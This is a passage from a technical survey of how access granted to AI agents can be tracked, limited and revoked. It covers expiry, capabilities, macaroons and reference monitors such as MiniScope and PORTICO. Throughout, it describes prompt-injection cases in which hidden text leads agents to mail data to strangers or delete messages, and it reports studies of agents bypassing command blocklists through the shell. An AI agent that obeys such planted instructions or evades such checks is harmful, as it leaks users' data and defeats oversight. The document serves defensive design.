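Shorter lifetimes help a lot at first, but even a token with almost no lifetime would leave 60 operations at the lower rate because of the delay. If the revocation message also goes to the document store, and the store refuses R's tokens after the same 30 seconds, the limit is 60 whatever the lifetime. Expiry then matters only if the message is lost, in which case it still caps the total, so early revocation and expiry work well together.

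In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at the identity company Okta, argues that credentials for fast agents should be limited by number of uses, not only by time. Once an agent reaches the limit, it must return to the issuer. In one simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per unit of time. A credential that lasted 60 units allowed 6,000 operations after revocation, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. South also recommends use limits for fast agents.

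The simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic, since 100 × 60 is 6,000. In another scenario, with slower agents, the time limit allowed about 30 operations and the use limit about 32, so counting uses doesn't always help. The principle is still sound, because a use limit doesn't weaken when an agent gets faster. But as Parakhin acknowledges, a hostile agent could choose the 50 most damaging operations, and deleting a database may take only one. A use limit with no end date is also a poor remedy for stale access, because an agent that stops with 12 uses left would still have them a year later.

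### Renewal that nobody decides on

The most serious objection is that software can renew access automatically. R's program may request a new token every five minutes for years after the contract job is done, so R never loses access even though each token is short-lived. The formula doesn't account for this, because it counts only what happens after someone has withdrawn access. Heartbeats can fail in the same way. If P finishes its work but keeps running on a server, it keeps R's and V's credentials valid.

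Defenders of expiry reply that renewal should depend on a reason for the access. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), each agent has a mandate, a registered statement of what it may do and until when. Before a service issues a short-lived token, it checks that the agent's credential is still valid, that the mandate hasn't expired and covers the requested action, and that a person has approved if the rules require it. The agent can renew its tokens automatically only until the mandate expires.

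In the contract job, D might last five minutes and R's mandate until Friday at 18:00. An issuer could also check before each renewal that the job is still open, so access ends early if the work finishes early. Someone still has to close the job, but the mandate sets a limit if they forget.

A person should decide whether to extend the mandate. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* recommends credentials that expire on their own, and a named owner and a review date for every agent from its first day. Its author works for a company that sells this kind of oversight, but the advice makes sense, because a renewal request needs to go to someone who knows what the agent is for. Owners may approve requests by reflex, but they will probably pay more attention to one a month than to one every five minutes, which is a good reason to give the mandate and the token separate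 end dates.

### Lapsed tokens, wrong clocks and new keys

Expiry can also stop work that someone needs. If V is sending five emails and its credential expires after the third, the last two clients get no email. With Deochake's recommended settings, a group of legitimate agents stops working after 40 seconds without heartbeats. Ordinary network faults should rarely cause this. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests, because an agent lost access only after missing several in a row. The figure rose to 10.8% when agents relayed heartbeats to only three others each, because the heartbeats never reached some agents.

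An operator can allow older heartbeats, or have P sign some in advance for a planned disconnection. Both keep the work going, but they also let a stopped agent keep its access for longer. For long tasks, it's better to renew early and warn the owner well before the mandate ends.

Some lapses go unnoticed for weeks. The Help Net Security article describes a hypothetical agent that updates a customer record, which a separate system uses to prepare renewal quotes. If the agent stops, the other system keeps producing quotes from old information. Expired access would cause the same problem, so a lapse should alert the owner as well as block the agent. Even so, once someone notices that access has lapsed, restoring it is usually easier than finding forgotten access.

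Clock errors are a smaller problem. If the document store's clock is slow, an old heartbeat looks newer than it is, and R keeps its access for longer. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds behind extended the maximum from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock has the opposite effect and may shut out legitimate agents. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the leaseholder stops slightly early by subtracting an allowance for clock error from its term. A hijacked agent might not stop early, so the service should include the allowance in its own check. With five-minute tokens, an error of a second or two hardly matters.

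Expiry is less effective when an agent uses a short-lived token to create something that lasts. R could use its last minute of access to create a permanent API key at the document store, and that key would still work after R's original token expired. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a token may already have produced another token, or a job that no longer depends on it.

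To prevent this, the store can block R from creating keys, or make every new credential expire no later than the token used to create it. Both rules have to apply at every service R can reach. Heartbeats alone don't solve the problem, because an ordinary API key at an outside service doesn't depend on P's signal. They could even make the problem worse during a partial rollout. Deochake suggests giving OAuth tokens a lifetime of, say, 24 hours and relying on heartbeats to end access sooner. A service that hadn't yet added the heartbeat check would presumably accept such a token for the full 24 hours.

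## The case for passing access only as capabilities

The third view concerns how agents get access, whereas complete records and end dates deal with access they already have. Its supporters want agents to act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references to what the agents may use. R can read a contract if it holds a reference to it, but otherwise can't request the contract at all, because there is no separate name, such as a file path, that R could send to the document store.

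Passing access only as capabilities would make tracking much simpler. R can read a contract only because it holds a reference to it, so the references themselves are a record of R's access that can't be out of date. In an access matrix, someone has to write that record separately, and it may be wrong. To find what R can reach, a program starts from the references R holds and follows them, as in the graph search described earlier.

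### Four ways to obtain a reference

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed this design in 1966. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, restate it as a model in which every program and resource is an object, and objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references. An object can obtain a reference in four ways:

| Way | Rule | In the contract job |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The reference exists when the system starts | The operator sets up P with references to R and V |
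| Parenthood | Whoever creates an object receives the only reference to it | R starts a helper, H, which only R can call |
| Endowment | The creator gives the new object some of its own references | R gives H a reference to one contract |
| Introduction | Someone who can call an object sends it a reference to another | R later sends H a reference to V |

These rules limit what a new sub-agent can reach. When H starts, it has at most the references that R had:

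refs(H) ⊆ refs(R).

After that, H can gain references only through messages from R or from objects with some connection to H. Suppose R gives H one contract object, which returns only text. Unless R sends H something more, H can't reach the mail service, whatever it reads and however many helpers it starts. If R also introduces H to V, H can ask V to send mail, but H still doesn't hold M.

Miller and Shapiro summarise the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references connects two groups of agents, nothing the agents do can connect the groups later. The take-grant model gives a similar guarantee only if new agents start with only what an existing agent gives them, and a capability system enforces this condition.

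Access lists work poorly for short-lived helpers. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that a list attached to a resource has to name everyone who may use it, which is hard to maintain when programs constantly start and stop. In practice the lists name user accounts, and every program a user starts gets all of that user's access. With capabilities, R could start fifty helpers and give each access to a single contract without anyone editing a list.

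### The confused deputy

Capabilities also help with a problem that can occur even when every permission is correct. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory, which also contained the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it, and the output replaced the billing records.

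The compiler was a *deputy*, a program that acts for others while holding access of its own. It was supposed to use the customer's access for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which to use for each. Hardy and his colleagues added a command for choosing between the two, then found that some programs needed more than two kinds of access. At one point, the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

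Under the capability solution, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a reference to the output file instead of a name. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no write reference to that file to give the compiler.

V is a deputy too. It holds M, a key that can send mail to any address, and it acts on requests from R. Suppose a contract contains a hidden instruction to send a copy to a stranger, and R repeats this in a message to V. R can't use M, but V can, and the mail service checks only the key. With capabilities, the user could give P a reference that sends mail only to the client, and P could pass it to V along with the job. V would hold that reference instead of a general mail key, so it couldn't send mail to the stranger even if R gave it the address.

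This weakness is common in current software. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. By default, all three limit which tools a model can call, but none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

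The model first has to produce such a call. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models that disguised malicious instructions as a necessary part of the task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. A better model reduces the risk, but an operator who wants to run thousands of cheap agents can't rely on the model to refuse.

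Capabilities don't remove the problem completely. If V holds one reference for mailing the client and another for mailing a supplier, hidden text might still cause its model to use the wrong one. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a program that tries all its keys until one works, which can still misuse a key unless it keeps track of what each is for. With only these two references, though, V can't mail anyone except the client and the supplier.

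### Taking a capability back

Once R holds a reference, nobody else can remove it. P can prepare for this by giving R a *revocable forwarder*, or caretaker, in place of the original reference:

```
make_revocable(target):
    forward(message):
        if target is empty: fail("access withdrawn")
        return target.send(message)
    revoke():
        target = empty
    return forward, revoke
```

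P calls this function with its own reference to the document store, gives `forward` to R, and keeps `revoke`. R can use `forward` as if it were the store. When P calls `revoke`, the forwarder loses its link to the store, and every later request through it fails. If R has passed `forward` to H, H loses access at the same moment, even if P never knew that H existed. P can also give V a separate forwarder to the same store and revoke R's access without affecting V's. If R has another reference to the store from someone else, that reference still works.

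Miller and colleagues trace the design to Redell's 1974 work. A long chain of agents could add many forwarders, and every message would have to pass through each one. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS avoid most of this delay by remembering where the chain ends.

A forwarder controls only the reference it wraps. Suppose R uses it to ask the store for a folder, and the store returns a direct reference to that folder. After P calls `revoke`, R can't use the store, but it can still open the folder. A *membrane* solves this by wrapping every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in another forwarder that the same call to `revoke` disables. R then loses access to the folder and to anything it got from the folder, as well as to the store.

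A membrane around each job would also deal with the forgotten scheduler. If V set up the weekly update with a wrapped reference to the mail service, the update would stop when P closed the job, even though nobody had recorded the scheduler's copy. But if only P can revoke access and it crashes first, nobody can shut the access off, so it makes sense to give the forwarders an expiry date too. A membrane lets ordinary text through, so R keeps anything it has already read.

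The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls access through capabilities, can revoke them without forwarders. It uses a *derivation tree* to record which capabilities came from which. If P has given copies of a capability to R and V, it can ask the kernel to revoke everything derived from its own. The kernel then deletes those copies but leaves P's in place. Ordinary use is fast because messages don't pass through a forwarder, but revocation takes longer when there are more copies to delete. For many kinds of resource, if R makes a further copy for H, the kernel usually places H's copy beside R's in the tree instead of below it. P can then revoke both, but R can't use the tree to revoke only H's.

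Another method is to search memory for old references. CHERI is a processor design in which pointers, the references programs use to find things in memory, are capabilities. The hardware marks each one with a hidden tag, which disappears if a program overwrites the pointer with ordinary data. When a program frees a block of memory, old pointers to it may remain elsewhere. The system holds the block back, sweeps the program's memory for tagged pointers to it, removes their tags, and only then lets the program reuse it. In *Cornucopia*, Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues (2020) tested such a system on a prototype processor. On a set of standard benchmarks, it added less than 2% to the running time on average and 8.9% in the worst case.

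A sweep works because the tags distinguish capabilities from other data and the system can examine all the relevant memory. An operator can't sweep for a token that R has sent to an agent at another company.

### Tokens that a holder can narrow

A reference passed between companies has to be sent as a string of characters, so something other than the hardware has to make it unforgeable. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced one solution in *Macaroons* (2014), a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

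Suppose the document store has a secret key *k* and issues P a macaroon for the contracts folder. The store computes the first signature from *k* and an identifier for the macaroon:

sig(0) = HMAC(*k*, identifier).

Anyone who adds a restriction uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

sig(*i*) = HMAC(sig(*i* − 1), restriction *i*).

The macaroon could reach H as follows:

| Step | Restrictions so far | Signature |
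|---|---|---|
| The store issues it to P | None | sig(0) |
| P narrows it for R | Read only | sig(1) |
| R narrows it for H | Read only; Acme contract only | sig(2) |

H receives the identifier, both restrictions and sig(2), but not the earlier signatures. When H presents the macaroon, the store repeats the calculation from *k* and compares the result with sig(2). It also checks that the request meets both restrictions. H would need sig(1) to remove "Acme contract only", and it can't derive sig(1) from sig(2). H can still add a restriction, such as an end date, and pass the narrower macaroon to another agent.

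This provides attenuation without a central server, but it depends on what each agent passes on. R still has its wider macaroon and could send H a copy of that instead. The store also has no record of H until H makes a request, and even then it may be unable to distinguish H from R. The store can refuse the original identifier, which invalidates every macaroon derived from it, including P's.

Someone also has to choose suitable restrictions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects the scope of a token by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, then uses macaroons to limit further delegation. The macaroons prevent later agents from widening the initial scope, but they can't correct it if it was too wide.

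The secret key causes another problem, which *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) aims to avoid. A service needs *k* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *k* can also create new ones. This does little harm if the document store checks only its own macaroons, but if twenty companies have to check the same token, any of them could forge it.

AIP, the Agent Identity Protocol, uses digital signatures instead. An agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to sign. For chains of agents, the protocol builds on an existing token format called Biscuit. Each agent adds a signed block to the token, as in this example from Prakash:

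| Block | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The root | The orchestrator may use any tool, delegate, and spend $5.00, with at most three delegations |
| 1 | Orchestrator | The research agent may search and browse, and spend $0.50 |
| 2 | Research agent | A temporary helper may search and spend $0.10 |
| 3 | Helper | The job is complete and cost $0.03 |

When the helper calls a search tool, the server checks every signature and tests the request against all the blocks together. If the research agent had tried to give the helper access to email, the server would have refused, because block 1 doesn't include email. Each delegation block must also give a reason, so the token records who passed access to whom and why. This is part of the record an auditor would want, but only those who receive the token can read it.

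The protocol has little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test with two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, tokens took 2.4 milliseconds to create, pass on and check, out of a total of about 2.7 seconds.

The security results are less informative. AIP rejected all 600 attacks, but these were six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens blocked four of the six kinds. The other two, excessive delegation and a missing reason, break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The tests show that the software enforces its own rules, and all of them ran on a single machine.

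Some of those rules are also weaker than they look. The helper's token has a $0.10 ceiling, but the server doesn't add up what the helper spends, so several calls could together cost more unless the surrounding software keeps count. Revocation mostly relies on tokens expiring, with a recommended lifetime of less than an hour. An agent's identity document can point to a list of revoked keys, but Prakash's published code doesn't enforce a check of that list.

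### Attenuation for data

Narrow tokens still don't prevent R from pasting a confidential contract into a message to V, which may then mail it to the client. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the limits to the data instead. It gives each piece of data a budget, the set of places the data may still go. A proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, tracks and checks the budgets. Because the agent doesn't hold them, the budgets aren't capabilities in the strict sense, but the same principle of attenuation applies, since a budget can only shrink as data move through the system.

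If a tool *t* combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of *y* is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where Pass(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have. For example, suppose the user may view a confidential contract on screen, but nobody may email it, while a public news article may go anywhere. A summary of both can appear on her screen but can't go into an email. If V tries to send it, the proxy blocks the call unless V has a signed, single-use exception for that request.

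Jiang and colleagues prove that if the proxy allows a call without an exception, every source that contributed to the call permitted its destination from the start. This follows because each step takes an intersection, which contains only destinations found in all of its inputs.

Identifying which sources contributed is harder. The proxy has no way to detect which texts in a model's context influenced its answer, so it treats all of them as sources. Once R has read the confidential contract, everything it writes in that session is subject to the contract's limits, even an unrelated note about the weather. Clearing these limits between tasks reduced wrong refusals on difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

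In the main test, Jiang and colleagues ran five models three times each on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. Without the proxy, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, between 0 and 4.8% succeeded, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The median delay was 0.13 milliseconds per call. The tasks focused on this type of attack, so the 25% to 68% range doesn't measure how often ordinary agents leak data.

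The results depended heavily on the *manifests*, files that describe where data come from and what each tool can do with them. With manifests written by experts, ChainCaps blocked every attack in a separate comparison. With naive ones, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks, and the agents completed only half of the harmless tasks. ChainCaps therefore still needs an accurate record, in the form of manifests that someone has to write and maintain.

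### Can anyone revoke a capability or list its holders?

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to a long-standing criticism. They agree that nobody can remove a reference from its holder, but say that a forwarder can make the reference useless, which is enough. Their argument is convincing if the forwarder was there from the start, because it is too late to add one once P has given R a direct reference. A platform should therefore use forwarders by default.

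Capabilities can be kept from spreading out of control, contrary to another common claim. In 1984, Boebert described an attack in which a low-clearance program stores a capability for writing to a public file, and a high-clearance program reads that capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file. Miller and colleagues show that this works only if permission to read or write data also covers capabilities. Most capability systems keep the two separate. In those systems, a program can be able to send another program text but not capabilities, and it can't send anything to a program it has no reference to.

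However, Miller and colleagues show that both criticisms are correct if capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and give away. Macaroons and AIP tokens are much closer to such keys than to protected references, because R can paste them into any message. AIP tokens record the intended recipient, but Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone from replaying a captured copy before it expires. A platform therefore doesn't get the full guarantees of object capabilities just because its tokens allow attenuation.

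It can also be hard to list who holds a capability. On a single machine, the kernel stores all the capabilities and could list them, but nobody can do this across several companies. An operator can end access without the list, because a forwarder cuts off all the holders at once, but an auditor needs it to check whether H can still read a contract. The forwarder's log may show only that someone made a request. R could give each recipient a separate forwarder and record who received it, though nothing forces R to do so.

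### Shells and copied tokens

The case for capabilities assumes that agents have no other way to get access. But many agents can run commands in a shell, where they usually have *ambient access*, which a program can use without presenting any particular reference. This access typically comes from the user account the program runs under.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives only two file names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access to do the copying. Ordinary systems still give `cat` the user's full access.

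If R has a reference to a single contract and also a shell under the user's account, an operator can learn almost nothing about R's reach from the reference. R could open every file the user can, including a configuration file that contains M. The ChainCaps results support this concern, since some of the attacks that still succeeded used shell commands or saved a script to run later, which the proxy couldn't fully observe. An operator can run the shell in a container, an isolated environment that holds only the job's files and no saved credentials. The container's contents are then the agent's endowment. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the benefits, and an agent that has both capabilities and an unrestricted shell is a good example.

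Copied tokens are harder to contain because language models work with text. If D appears in R's context, R might repeat it in a summary, a log or a message to V. Miller and Shapiro note that access to data depends on knowledge rather than permission, so anyone who can work out a private key has it. Similarly, anyone who reads D in a transcript may be able to use it until it expires.

A safer design keeps tokens away from the model. R receives a label such as "contract 1", and software outside the model replaces it with the real token when R makes a call. A copy of the label in a log is useless to anyone outside R's session. PORTICO, an agent system covered in the next section, uses handles tied to a single task. Zhou and Zhang describe two other systems that keep credentials with an intermediary. MiniScope forwards an agent's requests without giving the agent reusable credentials, while in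 SUDP a custodian carries out only the operation the user approved. A manipulated R can still request the wrong operation on "contract 1", so the intermediary has to decide whether to carry out each request.

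## The case for checking every use

The mail service already checks M every time V sends a message, but it has no information about the job, so it accepts the key on Monday just as it did on Friday. Supporters of the fourth view want a trusted checkpoint that checks each operation and refuses any that the job doesn't allow at that moment.

With such a checkpoint, it matters much less what an agent holds. V could keep its tools for years, but once an operator changed the rule at the checkpoint, V's next request would fail. She wouldn't have to find V or wait for anything to expire.

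### Complete mediation

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed *complete mediation* among their rules for secure design: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted on the course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). A reference monitor enforces this rule. It works only if agents can't bypass or alter it, and it should be simple enough for people to verify.

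An instruction in V's prompt doesn't meet these conditions, because hidden text in a contract might cause the model to ignore it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore treats everything the model writes as a request that software outside the model must approve.

The service's own check is also too broad. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as making a transfer, so the server can't distinguish the transfer a user asked for from any other the token permits. A checkpoint between the agent and the service can use information about the job, and one job may require several decisions. Reading a contract, showing it to V and mailing it to the client are separate operations, and Zhou and Zhang note that permission for one doesn't imply permission for the next.

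### Gateways that keep the credentials

An agent can't easily go around a checkpoint if only the checkpoint has the credentials. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway of this kind, for a single agent connected to services such as Gmail and Slack:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a plan, which lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope computes the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any that she hasn't already granted.
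3. The agent receives a session token, which it attaches to each call.
4. MiniScope intercepts the call and checks it against the permissions for that session.
5. If the call passes, MiniScope replaces the session token with the user's real credentials and forwards the call to the service.

With this arrangement, V would never hold M, so it couldn't leave a copy with the scheduler. It could leave a copy of its session token, but MiniScope discards the session's permissions when the session ends. However, the user can choose "Always allow", which carries a permission into every later session until she removes it, so stale access can build up inside the gateway.

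Computing the smallest set of permissions is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. Of the 37 operations in Google Calendar's interface, 24 are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy of scopes. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a variable *x*(*v*), which is 1 if it selects the scope and 0 otherwise. It then minimises

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*),

subject to the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Two sets could permit equally many operations but very different ones, and a count wouldn't show which was more dangerous.

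Even so, when Zhu and colleagues applied the method to nine connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, they found that six requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading.

The gateway added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of them, depending on how cautious the users were. Fixed rules or a language model simulated the users, so the simulation can't show whether real people would read the confirmation prompts.

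Zhu and colleagues give an example of an attack that MiniScope can expose, in which an email about a film night contains a hidden instruction to delete the message after replying. When the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope requests a much broader permission than the task should need from the user, who can refuse. But if the agent already has permission to send mail, the gateway won't stop it from mailing the wrong person. Permissions also accumulate during a session, because the solver keeps those the user has already granted when it computes what else a new plan needs.

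### Access that ends with a subtask

An agent may need a file for only one of the many subtasks in a session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a reference monitor for coding agents. PORTICO withdraws access to the file as soon as that subtask ends.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to `api.py`, then make a matching change in `serialization.py`, which converts data for sending or storage. The agent needs the second file only for that change. The repository also contains software packaging notes unrelated to the task.

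Santos-Grueiro distinguishes four sets of operations. Each contains the next:

available ⊇ reachable ⊇ admissible ⊇ executable now.

| Set | Condition | Writing to `serialization.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The software offers a suitable tool | The agent has a tool for writing files |
| Reachable | The runtime environment lets the tool get to the resource | The file is inside the agent's workspace |
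| Admissible | The rules allow the operation now or could allow it later | The task's rules allow it during the second change |
| Executable now | The agent has live permission for it | True only while that change is under way |

A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network connections, usually controls only what is reachable. Reading the packaging notes could be available and reachable but never admissible. Writing to `serialization.py` is admissible throughout the task, but PORTICO makes it executable only briefly.

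The rules come from a *task contract*, a file that someone writes before the agent starts. It lists the agent's initial access, the extra access it may request, the events that end this access, and operations that PORTICO must always refuse. Extra access then goes through four steps:

1. **Request.** The agent asks for a particular resource and effect, such as writing to `serialization.py`.
2. **Grant.** If a rule in the contract matches, PORTICO creates a *handle*, a reference tied to that resource, effect and grant. The agent can use it from its next step.
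3. **Invoke.** The agent uses the handle to read or write the file. PORTICO checks each time that the grant is still live.
4. **Close.** When a specified event occurs, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any later attempt to use it.

The timeout task goes as follows:

| Event | PORTICO's response | Can the agent write to `serialization.py`? |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Offers `api.py`, its test file and the test command | No |
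| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because no rule allows it | No |
| The agent requests access to `serialization.py` | Creates handles for reading and writing | Yes, from the next step |
| The agent reads and edits the file | Allows both operations | Yes |
| The tests pass | Closes the grant | No |
| The agent tries the old handle | Refuses, because the grant has ended | No |

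The agent may still remember the file's name and contents, but it can't use either to regain access. It also can't extend its access by claiming the work is unfinished. PORTICO accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test it ran itself, a signal from the software managing the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. Reopening a closed grant requires a new event from one of these sources.

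This matches access to how long the work takes much more closely than an expiry time does. Nobody has to guess whether the second change will take three minutes or thirty. But the contract has to specify an event that marks the end of the work, which is easy when a test exists and harder for a job such as checking a legal summary.

### How PORTICO performed

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that started with the same access as PORTICO and received the same grants at the same steps, but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the temporary resource again after the subtask ended, PORTICO refused in all ten runs, while the comparison system allowed it in all ten.

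In another test, an agent tried to write through an old handle in six scripted cases. PORTICO blocked all six writes, while the comparison system carried them all out. The result was the same when the language model Qwen3-Coder 30B was instructed to reuse old handles to write files, change version-control data or contact outside hosts, with two cases of each.

These tests are small and tightly controlled, and their outcome was almost certain because the comparison system lacked the step that makes a handle stop working. It therefore accepted old handles. The tests confirm that PORTICO enforces closure, but they don't show how often an agent would try to reuse old access in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro also warns against reading the results as estimates of how often attacks succeed.

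Another experiment tested whether hiding options from the agent helps. Both versions enforced the same rules, but one showed the agent a broader list of operations it could propose. Over 20 runs of four tasks, 84 proposals were blocked with the broader list and 67 with the shorter one. Neither version carried out a forbidden operation. In a separate set of eight tasks, the broader list led to fewer blocked proposals, 39 compared with 48. There is therefore little evidence that a shorter list generally leads agents to propose fewer forbidden operations.

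The broader tests better show how much PORTICO reduces task completion. Across 37 coding tasks with five runs each, an ordinary sandbox completed 97% of runs and PORTICO 87%. A version of PORTICO that couldn't grant extra access completed only 21%, so temporary grants recovered most of the lost work. PORTICO had no violations in these tests, but the same contracts defined both what it blocked and what counted as a violation.

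Tests on real Python projects were less favorable to PORTICO. In the main set, every system, even one with full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden operation, so the tests showed no safety benefit. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and model setup, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while the system that never withdrew access succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and sometimes the model didn't request access again.

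*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations should count wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. By those criteria, PORTICO's losses are substantial. They may still be acceptable for sensitive files, since a person can see that a task has stopped and reopen access.

### Checks that take history into account

Checking each operation separately can miss a dangerous combination, such as one agent or tool reading a confidential contract and another then mailing it out. Muruaga proposes a checkpoint that keeps a history of the whole session, including work that agents pass to each other.

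The checkpoint assigns every tool call to an action type, such as "read" or "send externally". Let *H* be the set of types that agents have already used in the session, and *X* the set of prohibited pairs. The checkpoint refuses a new action of type *t* if

{*h*, *t*} ∈ *X* for some *h* in *H*.

If reading and sending externally are a prohibited pair, R's first read puts "read" in *H*, and V's later attempt to send fails. The rule applies in either order, so sending a harmless email first would prevent R from reading anything afterwards. Longer prohibited sequences cover an agent that reads a file, writes a copy, and sends the copy to a colleague. A sub-agent inherits all its parent's prohibitions, so starting one doesn't avoid these rules.

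This is one of six conditions every action must meet. The checkpoint also verifies who is acting and checks that the request belongs to the current task, has a person's approval if its estimated impact is high, can be logged, and fits a purpose declared before the session. Agents must also stay within their permissions and budgets.

Muruaga proves that the pair rule prevents every prohibited outcome if the checkpoint considers actions one at a time and, for each outcome, *X* contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. Whichever action in a pair comes second, the first is already in *H*, so the checkpoint refuses the second.

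The condition on *X* matters. In 544 simulated attempts to steal data, the complete set of pairs blocked every attempt, but after Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% succeeded. In another test, the software inserted a malicious tool call after the agent's first legitimate one to simulate an attacker controlling the model. The checkpoint reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100%, depending on the setting, to zero, and that of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%.

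The checkpoint also blocked useful work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when it refused anything that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve it. In a matched comparison, a system called Progent, which checks tool calls against hand-written policies, also stopped every attack and blocked slightly less useful work. The tests therefore don't show that tracking combinations works better than well-written rules for individual calls.

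In the contract job, the user asked for the prohibited pair of actions, reading documents and mailing a client. Muruaga lets the declared purpose switch off a pair before the session starts. The pair rule then can't distinguish mailing the approved summary from mailing the whole contract to a stranger, and the design leaves checks on values such as the recipient to other software. An attacker could also have R read a contract in one session and V send it in another, so that neither session's history contains both actions.

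*Agenra* (2026) keeps more information, including where the values in a call came from, what a person has approved, and how often an agent has used a permission. Its checking program is written in Lean, a language that lets developers mathematically prove that code has certain properties. This reduces the risk of errors in the checking program, but developers still have to declare each tool's effects correctly.

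### Getting past the checkpoint

Putting a gateway in front of V wouldn't affect the scheduler's copy of M, so the operator would have to revoke M and give a new key only to the gateway.

An agent can also use shell commands to get around the checks. PORTICO tries to work out which files and network addresses a command will affect, and refuses commands it can't classify unless a person approves them. Lists of forbidden commands offer much weaker protection. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Researchers used a language model to suggest ways around the lists and tested them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

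A check can also come too late. Rashidi describes a flaw in older versions of the coding agent Claude Code that let code from an untrusted project run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed it. Checks closer to the operating system or network can catch some operations that a tool gateway misses. Zhou and Zhang mention ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, and AgentBound, which confines MCP servers.

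A gateway also concentrates risk, because an intruder who takes it over may get every credential it stores, and a fault can stop all the agents behind it. Muruaga's checkpoint blocks every action if it can't reach its log. This is sensible for payments, but an operator might prefer to let agents keep reading public files during an outage.

### Wrong labels and wrong contracts

A checkpoint has to identify the effect of each tool call, and a mistake can let through something the rules forbid. In one of Muruaga's tests, the software labelled two data-export tools as "write" instead of "send externally". The rule against combining two particular effects therefore didn't apply, and 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded. Muruaga reports that the same rule would have blocked both tools if they had been labelled correctly.

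The labels can also be accurate but too coarse. In the tests with a simulated compromised model, 14 of the 18 successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. More detailed labels would help, but someone has to write them and update them when a tool changes.

Sometimes the result of a call can't be labelled in advance. For example, R might make a permitted call that returns a new shared folder or engages another company's agent. Approval to create the folder doesn't determine who may read it, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) argues that what R may do with the new resource or agent requires a separate decision.

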